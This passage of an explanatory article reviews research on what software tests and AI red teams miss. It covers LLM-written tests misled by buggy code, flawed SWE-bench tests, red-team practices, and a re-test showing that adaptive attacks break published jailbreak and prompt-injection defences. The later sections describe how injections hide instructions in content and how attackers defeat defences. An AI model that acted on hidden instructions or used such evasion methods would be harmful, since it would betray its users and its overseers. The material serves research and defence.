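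Random tests discover the large classes quickly but then keep landing in them. Böhme and Paul therefore designed a hybrid in a longer version of the work, *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015). It starts with random tests and switches to directed ones once those are likely to discover more per unit of time. In simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both.

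### Which failures the tests find

Both formulas count finding any failure as success. Frankl and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. A program has one large failure region, reached by 1% of uses, and five small ones, each reached by 0.1% of uses. A tester with good intuition runs one test aimed at each region. Each test aimed at a small region has a 50% chance of hitting it, while the test aimed at the large region has a 1% chance.

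These six directed tests find at least one failure 97% of the time, while six random tests do so only 9% of the time. Suppose the developers fix every region the tests find and want the program to fail in at most 1% of uses. To meet that target, they have to fix either the large region or all five small ones. They succeed 4.1% of the time with the directed tests and 5.8% with the random ones, because every random test has a chance of hitting the large region. On average, the directed tests still leave the program slightly more reliable, with a failure rate of 1.24% compared with 1.44%. But a tester who saw only the number of bugs found would greatly overestimate this difference.

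A failure's frequency doesn't measure how much harm it does. Giving a stalker a customer's address is far worse than revealing that a neighbour ordered socks, but the formulas give both leaks equal weight. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993), in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, extended the model to include the harm from errors. According to Chen and colleagues, the best allocation when no test has failed is then proportional to each class's share of use times the harm done by a failure there. If leaks in the shop's rarest class did five times as much harm as the others, that class would get about 36 of the 100 tests instead of 10. But someone has to estimate the harm, and they may overlook cases like the stalker.

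### Classes and distributions that somebody chose

The guarantee for proportional sampling holds only if the classes cover every input. Suppose the shop's testers never think of long conversations in other languages and divide their 100 tests among the remaining three classes 45, 33 and 22, roughly in proportion to use. Their chance of finding a failure drops from 74% to 28%. Adding a class called "everything else" restores the guarantee in theory, but the testers then need a way to draw inputs from a class they can't describe.

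Sampling from real use avoids this problem because a Spanish conversation can turn up even if nobody thought to test Spanish. But it needs a record of real use, which a new product lacks. Chen and colleagues also note that usage changes over time and that different customers use the same product differently. They quote the testing author Boris Beizer, who wrote that without a rational basis for predicting users' behaviour, "it isn't even random testing, it's arbitrary testing." Treating all inputs as equally likely doesn't help with a chatbot, since nearly all possible strings of characters are gibberish.

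If the shop draws its "random" conversations from the logs of an older, English-only help page, only the two English classes can appear. Their combined failure rate is 0.14%, so 100 tests have a 13% chance of finding a failure instead of 73%. Using those logs has much the same effect as writing the English tests by hand, even though the testers didn't choose the individual inputs.

The model also assumes that testers recognise every failure they cause. If whoever judges the shop's conversations can't read the other languages and passes every conversation in them, even a perfect sample of real use exposes a leak only about 10% of the time. Choosing tests at random can correct for a mistaken belief about where failures are, but it doesn't improve the oracle, which decides whether each test passed.

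Frankl and colleagues warn against relying on testers' opinions of their own intuition, and recommend measuring how their tests compare with samples of real use. The shop could run 100 sampled conversations alongside its 100 directed ones and have people who read the relevant languages judge both. If the sample reveals leaks in classes that the directed tests barely cover, the testers have evidence that they are wrong about where the assistant is weak.

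## What test suites for code leave out

Students who spend an hour on an unfamiliar program may leave out tests that a professional team would eventually write. Developers of mature software projects have often extended their test suites for years, so inexperience and short sessions are less likely to explain the gaps that remain.

### Documented behaviour without a test

In *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, Paul and Holmes (2026) compared the documentation of ten popular open-source Java libraries with the libraries' tests. One example is emptyArray, a method (a named piece of code that does one job) that is documented as always returning the same empty array. The developers' only test for it checks that the array is empty. This test runs every line of the method, so line coverage, a common measure of thoroughness, is 100%. But if somebody changed the method to create a new array each time,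 the test would still pass, and programs that rely on getting the same array could break.

To find such gaps automatically, Paul and Holmes used a language model to list the behaviours a developer would expect from each method, based on its documentation and code. They then traced which tests ran the method and used the model to identify which of the listed behaviours each test checked. The model listed 20,729 behaviours for 8,922 methods and found no test for 5,083 of those behaviours.

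Some of these 5,083 were false alarms. A model from another company reviewed them all, accepting 4,722 as gaps and rejecting 361. Paul and Holmes then checked 50 of the accepted gaps and 50 of the rejected ones by hand. They judged 38 of the accepted gaps to be real, along with 5 of the rejected ones. Applying those rates to the full numbers gives

4,722 × 38/50 + 361 × 5/50 ≈ 3,625

or 17.5% of all the behaviours on the list. With samples this small, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Paul and Holmes treat the estimate as a lower bound, because the model may have left some behaviours off its list or given tests credit for checks they don't make.

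The share of untested behaviours ranged from 6.6% in a library for reading command-line options to 29.3% in one for drawing charts. Even among methods with full line coverage, where every line ran during testing, 38.2% had at least one behaviour that the model marked as untested. Mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to see whether the tests detect them, was a better guide, but 29.6% of methods with a perfect mutation score still had at least one such behaviour.

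The test suites often left out behaviours that developers can test with ordinary methods, such as raising an error when an input is missing, leaving the original data unchanged and handling empty inputs. An untested behaviour may still work correctly, so most of these gaps are not necessarily blind spots. Five of them did reveal inconsistencies, which the libraries' maintainers fixed after Paul and Holmes reported them.

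### Untested error handling

Missing tests for errors can have serious consequences. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data, including Cassandra and Redis. These systems were designed to keep working when individual components failed. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, where most or all users lost service or data, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly.

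The events leading up to a failure were often so complicated that a tester would have had little chance of guessing them. But a tester can check an error handler by simulating the error, without knowing what will cause it. The shop's developers, for example, could make the order database stop responding and see what the assistant tells the customer. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of error-handling code could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures.

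Test suites still trigger errors much less often than they exercise normal behavior. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) examined methods that raised exceptions (signals that report an error) while test suites were running. Half of these methods raised an exception in at most 10% of their calls. This doesn't prove that tests are missing, because a single call can be enough to test an error.

### When a model writes the tests

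Automatically generated tests leave gaps too. On four of the ten libraries, Paul and Holmes examined tests from EvoSuite, which searches for tests that run more of the code, and ASTER, which uses a language model. EvoSuite's tests missed 20.6% of the expected behaviours and ASTER's missed 27.1%, while the developers' own suites for those libraries missed about 16%. The comparison is rough because each generator covered a different set of methods. Neither generator uses the documentation as a guide. Such tools can run more of a program's lines than developers' tests do, as researchers showed with KLEE, a generator based on constraint solving, but a test can run a line without checking that it does what it should.

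Code is an even worse guide when it contains a bug. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked 11 language models to write tests for 318 methods with real bugs from open-source Java projects. They ran each test on both the buggy method and a fixed version. They called a test "effective" if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one, and "misguided" if it did the opposite.

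One of the methods, StringUtils.equals, should return "true" when two pieces of text contain the same characters. Java can store text in several forms, including String and StringBuilder, and the form should make no difference. The buggy version used String's own comparison, which returns "true" only if both texts are Strings, so it returned "false" when comparing "abc" stored as a String with "abc" stored as a StringBuilder. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the answer "false". The test passes on the buggy code but will fail if somebody fixes the bug, making the fix look like a mistake.

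Zhao and colleagues varied the models' input. The table gives the average share of tests that were misguided or effective. Most of the other tests passed on both versions of the code, so they neither exposed the bug nor required the buggy behavior.

| What the model saw of the method | Misguided | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Fixed code | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| A description of its purpose, without the code | 2.7% | 4.5% |
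| A description written after looking for mistakes, without the code | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| A description together with the buggy code | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.6% | 2.5% |

When given the buggy code, the models wrote about eight times as many misguided tests and a third as many effective ones as when given the fixed code. Developers looking for a bug don't have the fixed code, but the comparison shows how much the bug affects the tests.

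The same models wrote the descriptions by reading the buggy code and stating what the method was for, without quoting the code. The method's name and the surrounding code often reveal its purpose even when the method is wrong. For StringUtils.equals, the description led the model to write a test that required "true" and exposed the bug. Leaving the buggy code next to the description removed most of the benefit. Telling a model to look for bugs and then write tests, with the code still in view, also helped little, producing 3.9% misguided tests and 3.1% effective ones.

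A description can also repeat the bug. Zhao and colleagues found that, of the 318 descriptions Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after looking for mistakes, 198 gave the correct behaviour and 48 preserved the bug. The model still wrote misguided tests for 43 methods, and 24 of these had descriptions that preserved the bug. Looking for mistakes also led models to invent requirements, and the share of tests that failed on both versions rose from about 16% to 18%. Even with these descriptions, models exposed the bug in an average of only 87 of the 318 methods.

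All 11 models are now old, and newer ones may infer a method's purpose better. But greater ability may not be enough, because the models that wrote the most effective tests from fixed code also tended to write the most misguided tests from buggy code.

Developers may not notice these omissions from the usual measurements. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), a companion study of more than 100,000 generated tests, found that coverage did not reliably indicate bug-finding ability when the code given to the model might already be buggy.

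Someone therefore has to check what the generated tests require. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) describes 12 ways engineers may trust test-writing agents too much. They may accept the agent's choice of what to test, its expected results, or its assurance that a rewritten test still serves the original purpose. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers at work and classified nearly half of their actions as biased, with a higher rate for actions involving a language model. They studied programming in general, so we still don't know how often developers accept misguided tests.

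### Tests written around one solution

A test can also be too strict, which matters for SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that measure how well AI agents repair and extend real software. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a change, called a patch. The patch counts as working if it passes a set of hidden tests. Most of these tests were written by the developers who originally solved the problem, to check their own solution.

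*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to fix a form that crashed when a user entered a very large year. The hidden test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", which the task description never mentions. A patch that returns whatever the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

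Expert review has not kept such tests out. Three engineers reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. It later audited 138 of these that its o3 model often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, before counting any flaws in the other 362. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

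Aggarwal and Hu had two language models look for tests that would reject a reasonable solution. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. Aggarwal and Hu then checked the Verified flags by loosening the tests and rerunning 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests without breaking anything else, and 61% of them passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also made a model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% then passed, compared with 61% for the flagged tests. The difference suggests that many of the flagged tests were too strict, but some of the 61% may be wrong in ways that the loosened tests no longer check.

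*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. In 141 of them, the main problem was a test that required something the instructions didn't mention. In about half of the 480, it was a fault in the grading software or its setup. When engineers rewrote a task's instructions after an audit, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' solution had to solve it from the new text. The team kept the rewrite only if the colleague's solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check because the colleague can't fill in missing requirements from memory. The best system solved 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark.

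The same benchmarks also pass wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Earlier studies of SWE-bench, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), had put the share of wrong patches that pass at 7.8% and 12.75%. The stronger tests may be too strict, so the 19.8% could include some correct patches.

In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error at once. They had AI agents write tests for 300 programming tasks, then ran each suite on the original program, five correct solutions and five incorrect ones. A suite succeeded only if it failed the original program, passed every correct solution and failed every incorrect one. The usual method uses only the original program and a single correct solution, the reference. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on 59.7%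 of tasks by that standard and on 28.0% when its suites were checked against all the solutions.

Li and colleagues examined 286 of the agents' failures. In half of them, the tests judged a behaviour wrongly, and in about a third, the tests never tried the input that would have exposed the fault. One suite for comparing poker hands never compared a straight starting with an ace to three of a kind, so it passed a program that misread the straight. Another suite gave a program text with unmatched brackets but only counted the items in the output, so it didn't detect that the program had discarded valid ones.

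TestPrism may itself mislabel some wrong solutions as correct. Li and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it passed the tests that came with the task, and some of the tasks come from the SWE-bench family. Two experts reviewed those tests and discarded tasks with unresolved problems, but review by three experts per task had not been enough to remove all the flawed tests from SWE-bench Verified. If a wrong solution counts as correct, an agent loses credit for a test that rightly rejects it.

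### Ignorance, cost and reuse

Most of these studies don't show whether a test is missing because the developers never thought of it or because they had no time to write it. Paul and Holmes looked for behaviours in documentation, so somebody had usually thought of them, though perhaps not the person who wrote the tests. They argue that developers' inattention is not the cause, since the automatic generators EvoSuite and ASTER leave gaps as well. But these generators don't use the documentation, and developers may leave something out for different reasons. Yuan and colleagues worked from failure reports and discussions between users and developers, which show what broke but not necessarily what the test writers knew beforehand.

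The experiment with buggy code does separate the two causes, at least for language models. The models had the same task whether they saw the buggy or the fixed code, and they wrote almost the same number of tests, on average about 3,540 for the buggy code and 3,580 for the fixed code. Only the code differed, so a lack of time or computing power can't explain why one version led to so many more misguided tests.

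Li and colleagues also held the computing budget fixed in one experiment. Agents wrote three sets of tests, each with its own solution to the task. Submitting one set at random succeeded 21.0% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. When the agents instead ran their tests on one another's solutions, reviewed the disagreements and corrected the errors, the success rate rose to 27.7%. With Kimi K3, it rose from 22.7% to 29.0%. Some of the failures therefore came from assumptions that another solution could expose and that the agents could correct without a larger budget.

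The strict tests in SWE-bench have a different cause. Django's developers used a test for "0-0-0" to check whether their own repair worked, and they had no reason to allow for every other possible repair. The test became unfair when the benchmark's creators used it to judge solutions it was never meant for. Giving Django's developers more time would not have prevented this.

For human testers, the clearest evidence on the role of time comes from the experiments that varied how much time students had. The students still preferred expected cases when they had no deadline. None of the studies above included a similar experiment with developers who had written a mature suite. One way to run one would be to ask developers what their suite leaves out before showing them a list of its gaps. If they can already name most of the gaps, they probably need more time or better priorities. If the list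 surprises them, more time might only produce more tests of the behaviours they already had in mind.

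## What human red teams look for and what they pass over

Red-teamers need some idea of what a failure looks like before they can search for one, so they tend to look for the kinds they expect. This limits their testing even though they set out to make the system fail, which should keep them from checking only that it works. If they picture failure as a malicious user extracting a bomb recipe, they will write the requests such a user would make, and may never test whether the system gives bad advice about a pension.

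### How the set-up narrows the search

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually well-documented exercise. The AI company Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States to attack its models, mostly through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and published the 38,961 attacks they made.

The brief asked people to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave them a few example topics and otherwise left them to be creative. Someone following this brief has little reason to ask an innocent question about a tax form and check the answer.

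After each message, the red-teamer saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined because people disagree about it, so red-teamers judged replies by their own idea of harm. A red-teamer who didn't recognise a coded insult would have counted that attack as a failure.

To protect the red-teamers, the instructions also encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. This probably means fewer attacks on the subjects that most people find upsetting.

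Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who finished quickly earned more per hour. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, which leaves little room for failures that develop slowly. Workers could do as many sets as they liked, and about 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks. The dataset therefore mostly reflects what those people thought to try. Of the 115 red-teamers who answered a survey about themselves, none was under 25 and only two were 65 or older.

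Exercises also differ in the time and access they give testers. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers had time limits, set either per person or per task, while experts sometimes got versions of a model without its safety guardrails.

### Definitions of harm that pass from one dataset to the next

Many researchers use an existing dataset of attacks instead of recruiting attackers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use such datasets. All had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the findings may not apply to red-teaming inside AI companies.

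Twenty of the 22 thought of red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They cared about how often attacks succeeded, how varied the attacks were and how much of the space the attacks covered. The other two treated it as detecting content defined in advance as harmful, such as hate speech.

Even an open-ended search needs a rule for recognising success. Ten participants reused existing datasets and generally adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. Some drew on AdvBench, a widely used list of about 500 requests that a model should refuse. One participant considered a dataset representative because it covered every category in a published list of risks. That standard can't reveal a gap in the dataset when the harm is also missing from the list.

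Reusing a dataset also carries over any repetition in it. One participant said that BeaverTails, another popular dataset, labels more than 100 harmful actions but that many of its entries reword the same action. The shop's testers had the same problem with their list of English requests.

People who wrote their own datasets had to decide what to leave out. One team collected social stigmas from published papers and by asking people, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

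Nineteen participants worked on single-turn prompts and only three on longer conversations. One of the three explained that a model may refuse a direct question about building a bomb, yet give instructions after a conversation that hides the purpose. Others found that the language of a prompt could change the result. When one asked whether long phone use would harm his eyesight, the answer in English was that his eyesight would inevitably be ruined, while the answer in Chinese was not to worry. Another found that mixing several languages in one sentence was an effective attack. Another participant couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

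Several participants knew that context, language and conversation length matter, but most of the work left them out. Some of these omissions look deliberate. For example, using the same dataset as earlier papers makes results easier to compare. Participants also valued help from other fields, but none had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 published papers on red-teaming and found that 53 of them also reused an existing list of risks. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

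Wan and colleagues then tested whether the choice of evaluator matters. They attacked two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and gave the same responses to eight automated evaluators that earlier papers had used. For one attack, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the model and the evaluator.

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
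| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% |

A researcher using the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama-3 was safer, and one using OpenAI's tool could conclude the opposite. The human reader found little difference. On Llama-3, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 attacks that the human counted as successful, and 14 of those were requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's tool had no category for misinformation and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels came from one of the researchers and could themselves be wrong. Still, the results support the argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, that attack success rates are not comparable when studies define success differently.

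### What an organisation wants its red team to find

Employers also influence how red teams search for failures. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Most said red-teaming began only after the software was built, in some cases just before its release. By then, a serious finding can require expensive changes and delay the launch.

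One participant's team found a way to pause the sensors that supplied a weather-forecasting system. The defenders could not fix the problem, and the leadership angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks. Another participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win. In both cases, superiors put pressure on the team to stop because of what the tests were finding, regardless of whether further tests would find more.

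Some organisations reduced harm to a list of words. At one social media company, four people checking an AI that wrote comments under users' posts divided up a list of forbidden keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. An expert testing a government chatbot wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. Such tests pass cruel or false replies that avoid the listed words. The aim could also be modest, as at an online retailer where an engineer said her company would try to be "the second least" compliant with safety rules.

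Working closely with developers can narrow what red teams look for. One participant said that red-teamers who knew how a model had been trained tended to look for bugs along the same lines. A manager told another team not to bother with attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. The manager expected the system to withstand those attacks, and the team could easily have checked whether it did.

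Few of the red-teamers had any contact with users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's shop.

The 17 interviews, many of them with people who had less than a year's experience, can't establish how common these practices are. They do show that a team can leave failures untested even when it has enough ideas. For example, more imaginative testers would not have helped the team that had already broken into the weather system.

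Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, propose starting red teaming much earlier, when a project is still an idea and the red team can ask whether it needs AI at all. They also want red teams to examine the whole system and the people around it, not only the model. Their case rests on experience in the military and in cybersecurity, so the benefit for AI systems still needs testing. But findings made before the software exists would at least be easier to act on.

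### Telling red-teamers where to look

Google DeepMind's STAR project tried to control the search through its instructions. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, generated a separate brief for each conversation from up to five parameters:

- the rule that the chatbot should break
- how aggressively to attack
- a use to imitate, such as looking up information
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose
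- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

One brief might ask a red-teamer to pretend to be looking up facts and use any trick available to get the chatbot to produce a stereotype about Black women. In January 2024, participants in the United States held 8,360 such conversations, averaging about 16 turns.

Two annotators rated on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged cases involving rules in their own fields. For attacks on a demographic group, the project tried to use annotators who belonged to that group.

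The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the groups, except for those, such as Asian men, from which the project couldn't recruit enough people. The random combinations also showed that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, and that its results for combined groups were not simply the sum of its results for race and for gender. Separate tests of race and gender could have missed these patterns.

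STAR's designers still chose the parameters. They tested only in English, and their target groups covered race and gender but not disability, age or religion. Instructions like STAR's can make red-teamers cover a list evenly, but someone first has to think of what to put on it.

### Red-team attacks compared with failures in use

Weidinger and colleagues also compared four sets of conversations: STAR, Anthropic's attacks, a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and conversations from 2023 that ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged because it behaved undesirably. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each set, used software to sort them into 20 clusters by similarity, and labelled each cluster by theme. The table shows the share of each set that fell into eight of these clusters.

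| Theme | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Chatbot unable to respond | 5.3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
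| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |

Advice and recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 conversations that users flagged, but only 20 of the 3,767 in Anthropic's red-team set and 16 of the 3,883 in DEF CON's. The first three themes together made up 49% of the flagged conversations but at most 1.3% of any red-team set.

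Open-ended instructions did not produce a broader search. The three largest clusters held 52% of Anthropic's attacks, 43% of DEF CON's and 56% of STAR's. STAR's attacks were about as concentrated as the others, but on subjects its designers had chosen, such as bias and medicine.

The difference between red-teamers and users partly reflects their different aims. Users flag annoying replies as well as potentially harmful ones, while a red team looking for dangerous content can reasonably ignore a dull restaurant recommendation. Users who want help with a crime have no reason to flag a chatbot that provides it, so flagged conversations will miss some of the worst failures. The sets also came from different models, and STAR's red-teamers couldn't upload files, which may explain some of the gap in image analysis.

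The clusters show what people talked about but don't measure how much harm the replies could do. Some of the 954 conversations about advice may contain a dangerous suggestion about money or a family dispute, and others may only be unhelpful. Until someone judges them by the same rules the red teams used, the table is good evidence that red teams rarely tested this kind of conversation, but weak evidence that they missed serious harm in it.

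A newer comparison, *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It followed 87 educators who built 214 chatbots during an online course about AI. Some of the chatbots, 36 in all, later had real users, mainly in colleges. For each of those 36, Xiao and colleagues listed the kinds of use that occurred and checked whether the builder had tried them beforehand.

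The educators who built the chatbots had tried 91% of the ordinary uses, but only 6 of the 23 adversarial ones, such as getting the chatbot to write an essay or hand over an answer. Giving away answers made up 38% of the failures with real users, compared with 4% in the educators' own tests. In 92% of these failures with real users, the chatbot had already been instructed not to give direct answers. The educators had foreseen the problem, but most had not tried to get the chatbot to break the rule. Users sought answers from eight of the chatbots, and the educators had tested for this in only two.

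Chatbots whose builders had tested more did not fail less often. With only 36 chatbots, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from testing, and some builders may have tested more because they had noticed problems. The builders were also educators, not professional red-teamers. But they tested with a cooperative student in mind, much as red-teamers tested with a malicious user in mind, and each group neglected the other's kind of user.

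In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) suggest combining red-teaming, to look for failures, with field testing, to measure how often they occur in ordinary use. A field test could also turn up bad advice that a red team had no reason to look for.

### Whether different people find different failures

Researchers often recommend more varied red teams, reasoning that people base their attacks on their own experience. The idea is plausible, but few studies have tested it. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't test it because their survey of red-teamers was anonymous, so they had no way to link the answers to the attacks.

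STAR ran a rare controlled test in which members of a demographic group made half of the attacks on that group and other people made the rest. Group members got the chatbot to break at least one rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for the others. Group members got it to break the specific rule they had been told to target in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

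This result doesn't settle the question, because it measures how often attacks worked, not which failures they exposed. Two groups of red-teamers could succeed equally often with completely different attacks. The instructions also specified which group to target, and a red-teamer's background may matter most when they don't. A Spanish speaker on the shop's red team might be the first to think of writing in Spanish, but once the instructions include "try Spanish", her colleagues who speak it can do so too.

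Alvarado Garcia and colleagues think that people's professional training shaped whether they saw red-teaming as a search or as content detection. The two who saw it as content detection came from language processing, and both studied conversations of several turns, which only one of the other 20 did. But two people are too few to establish that training made the difference, and most of the other 20 also had expertise in language models or language processing.

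The evidence is somewhat better for the people who judge the results. In STAR, annotators who belonged to the targeted group judged that the chatbot broke a rule in 45% of conversations. For other annotators, the paper's text gives 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%. The higher figures are more believable because these annotators flagged about 41% of conversations for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes when the paper reports the two separately. The gap is probably six or seven percentage points rather than 15.

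Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant, with flagging rates of 50% for group members and 41% for others. Group members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while other annotators were more inclined to excuse replies that came with a disclaimer. The higher rate is not necessarily more accurate, but it shows that a red team can record a conversation that group members would flag and still count it as a pass. Asking members of the targeted group to review existing conversations may therefore reveal failures without new attacks.

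## Evaluations that passed systems which later failed

A red team that wrongly passes a harmful reply may never find out. Developers usually learn of such mistakes later, when somebody attacks the system harder or it fails in use. Investigations of these failures often record what the developers tested and why the results satisfied them, which helps explain why they missed the problem. The developers may have been wrong about how the system could fail, or they may have known about the risk and skipped the test because it was expensive or because they wanted to release the system. If the system was a defence against attacks, the later attack may have been stronger than any the developers could have tried.

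### Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections

AI developers often defend their systems against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. A seller could attack the shop's assistant this way by putting instructions in a product description.

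Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 such defences. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. They had typically tested with a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, or with a general-purpose attack program that was given little computing power and not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence. Three of their four methods were automated and improved attacks over many rounds. One used the model's internal calculations, another trained a separate model to write attacks, and the third repeatedly varied the most promising attacks. The fourth method was an online contest with more than 500 human participants. The table shows the automated attacks' results.

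| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording that steers the model towards its task or away from harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for each |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Uses a separate detector to block suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
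| Relies on a check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% or 95% for MELON |

The defences had done much better in earlier tests. When Nasr and colleagues ran a benchmark's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% of the attacks succeeded. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, and Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best.

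This happened partly because the same belief shaped both the defence and its tests. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, on the theory that injections work by distracting the model from that request. It may do well against a list of distracting attacks, but attacks that work differently can still get through. Similarly, the developers who trained models on known attacks expected the training to carry over to new ones, but they tested this only weakly by using a list of other known attacks.

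The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request and checks whether the model takes the same actions. It assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the second run. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 95% of the time, but an automated search that used no information about it still succeeded 76% of the time. The defence would therefore have failed most of the time even if the method had been kept secret.

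Data Sentinel's developers trained their detector to resist adaptive attackers and tested it on some adaptive attacks of their own, but those attacks were much weaker than the ones Nasr and colleagues later used. Deciding to test against an attacker who knows the defence helps only if the testers can think of, or search for, what that attacker would do.

Strong attacks also take a lot of resources. One widely used attack program runs for 500 rounds and sends the model 512 queries in each, or 256,000 in total, to find a single short piece of text. Few research groups could organise a contest for 500 people either. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. When the target was a detector, they also gave the search program its confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker might not have. Their results therefore show that somebody with enough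 resources can break these defences, but not how much effort it takes. They think detectors are still worth using against unsophisticated attackers.

A stronger attacker is only part of the explanation, though, because the attacks were not fundamentally new. Nasr and colleagues adapted existing ideas, and security researchers had known for years that such adaptation was necessary. Not every attack needed a lot of computing power, either. On a selected set of scenarios, the human contestants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Developers could easily have made at least a modest attempt of this kind, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that they spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand. Low attack success rates also make a defence look better in a publication, but the re-tests provide no evidence about the developers' motives.

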